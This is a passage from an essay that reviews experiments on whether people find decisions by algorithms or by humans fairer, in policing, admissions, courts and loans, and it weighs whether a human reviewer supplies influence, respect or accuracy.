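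Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also describe several studies in which the machine did better:

- Miller and Keiser showed Black participants a picture suggesting that their town's police force had few Black officers. These participants preferred a red-light camera to an officer for enforcing traffic rules.
- Marcinkowski and others found that students thought university admission by an algorithm fairer, and less biased, than admission by a committee.
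- Araujo and others found similar ratings for humans and algorithms in general, but people judged the algorithm fairer when the consequences were severe, such as a decision to bring criminal charges.
- Nagtegaal found that public employees thought an algorithm fairer for simple tasks and a human fairer for complex ones that are hard to quantify.

Expected bias explains the first two results well. A camera photographs every car that runs the light, and the students said they thought the algorithm was less biased. Expected bias explains Nagtegaal's result less well, since a simple task leaves a biased official little room to discriminate. People may just think machines are suited to calculation. Araujo's result is the hardest to reconcile with the court experiments, where the stakes were also high and people preferred the human.

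Race doesn't predict these preferences in any simple way. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's sample, Black participants rated the procedures as more accurate than other participants did, including the procedure that used only the algorithm (5.34 compared with 4.68). Some Black participants may expect less bias from a machine than from a police officer, while others may expect it to repeat the bias in past decisions. Miller and Keiser's experiment suggests that these preferences depend a lot on which humans people have in mind.

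The freelancer might reasonably want a human to decide because a person could understand what an operation does to a year's income. An applicant whom other banks have refused loans because of her accent or surname might prefer an automated decision. A bank that let each of them choose who or what decided would give them a small amount of decision control, over the procedure but not the result.

### Influence, respect or accuracy

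The public-sector experiment gives the clearest evidence about accuracy. Perceived accuracy helps explain why people prefer a human and an algorithm together to a human alone, but not why they dislike the algorithm alone. Even the first finding is less certain than it looks, because participants rated fairness and accuracy one after the other, and those who liked a procedure may have rated it as more accurate for that reason.

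Respect and influence are harder to separate because almost every human in these experiments supplied both. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach list this as a limitation of their study, since any human who took part could at least in theory reverse the algorithm. The policing scenario helps separate them, though only partly. If a human mattered mainly as a sign of respect, the officer alone should have scored higher than the algorithm alone, but she didn't. An officer who did her own analysis alongside the algorithm scored about half a point higher than either alone. People who trusted neither much seem to have wanted each to check the other.

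| What the human might supply | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Real influence | A human who always makes her own analysis scores higher than one who usually relies on the algorithm | In courts, a minimal review closes the gap as well as a thorough one |
| A sign of respect | People rate AI judges lower on how they treat people | Workers feel no more respected by a manager than by an algorithm after bad news; a police officer alone scores no higher than an algorithm |
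| An impression of accuracy | People think a careful human with an algorithm the most accurate, and this partly explains her advantage | The algorithm alone seems about as accurate as a human alone, but less fair |

The most plausible reading is that people want someone who could step in if the machine made an obvious mistake, but don't look closely at whether that person does. On this reading, what matters is a belief that the reviewer, not the applicant, has the power to correct mistakes, more than a feeling of being heard. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach didn't ask about voice, and their main question was about the procedure in general.

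None of these studies observed whether people abided by a decision. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked participants whether they would want each procedure for a decision about themselves and for decisions about the public, and the answers hardly differed. This is some evidence that participants weren't indifferent to strangers, but people who want a procedure in advance may still not accept a refusal it produces.

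Researchers could test whether people want respect or the correction of mistakes by comparing two reviewers. One would be an employee who reads every refused application and writes a personal reply but cannot change the result. The other would be a second program, built by another company, that checks every refusal and can reverse it. If people want respect, the employee should raise acceptance and the second program should not. If they want mistakes corrected, the second program should raise acceptance more than the employee does, and a bank could offer it for all 300 refusals a day.
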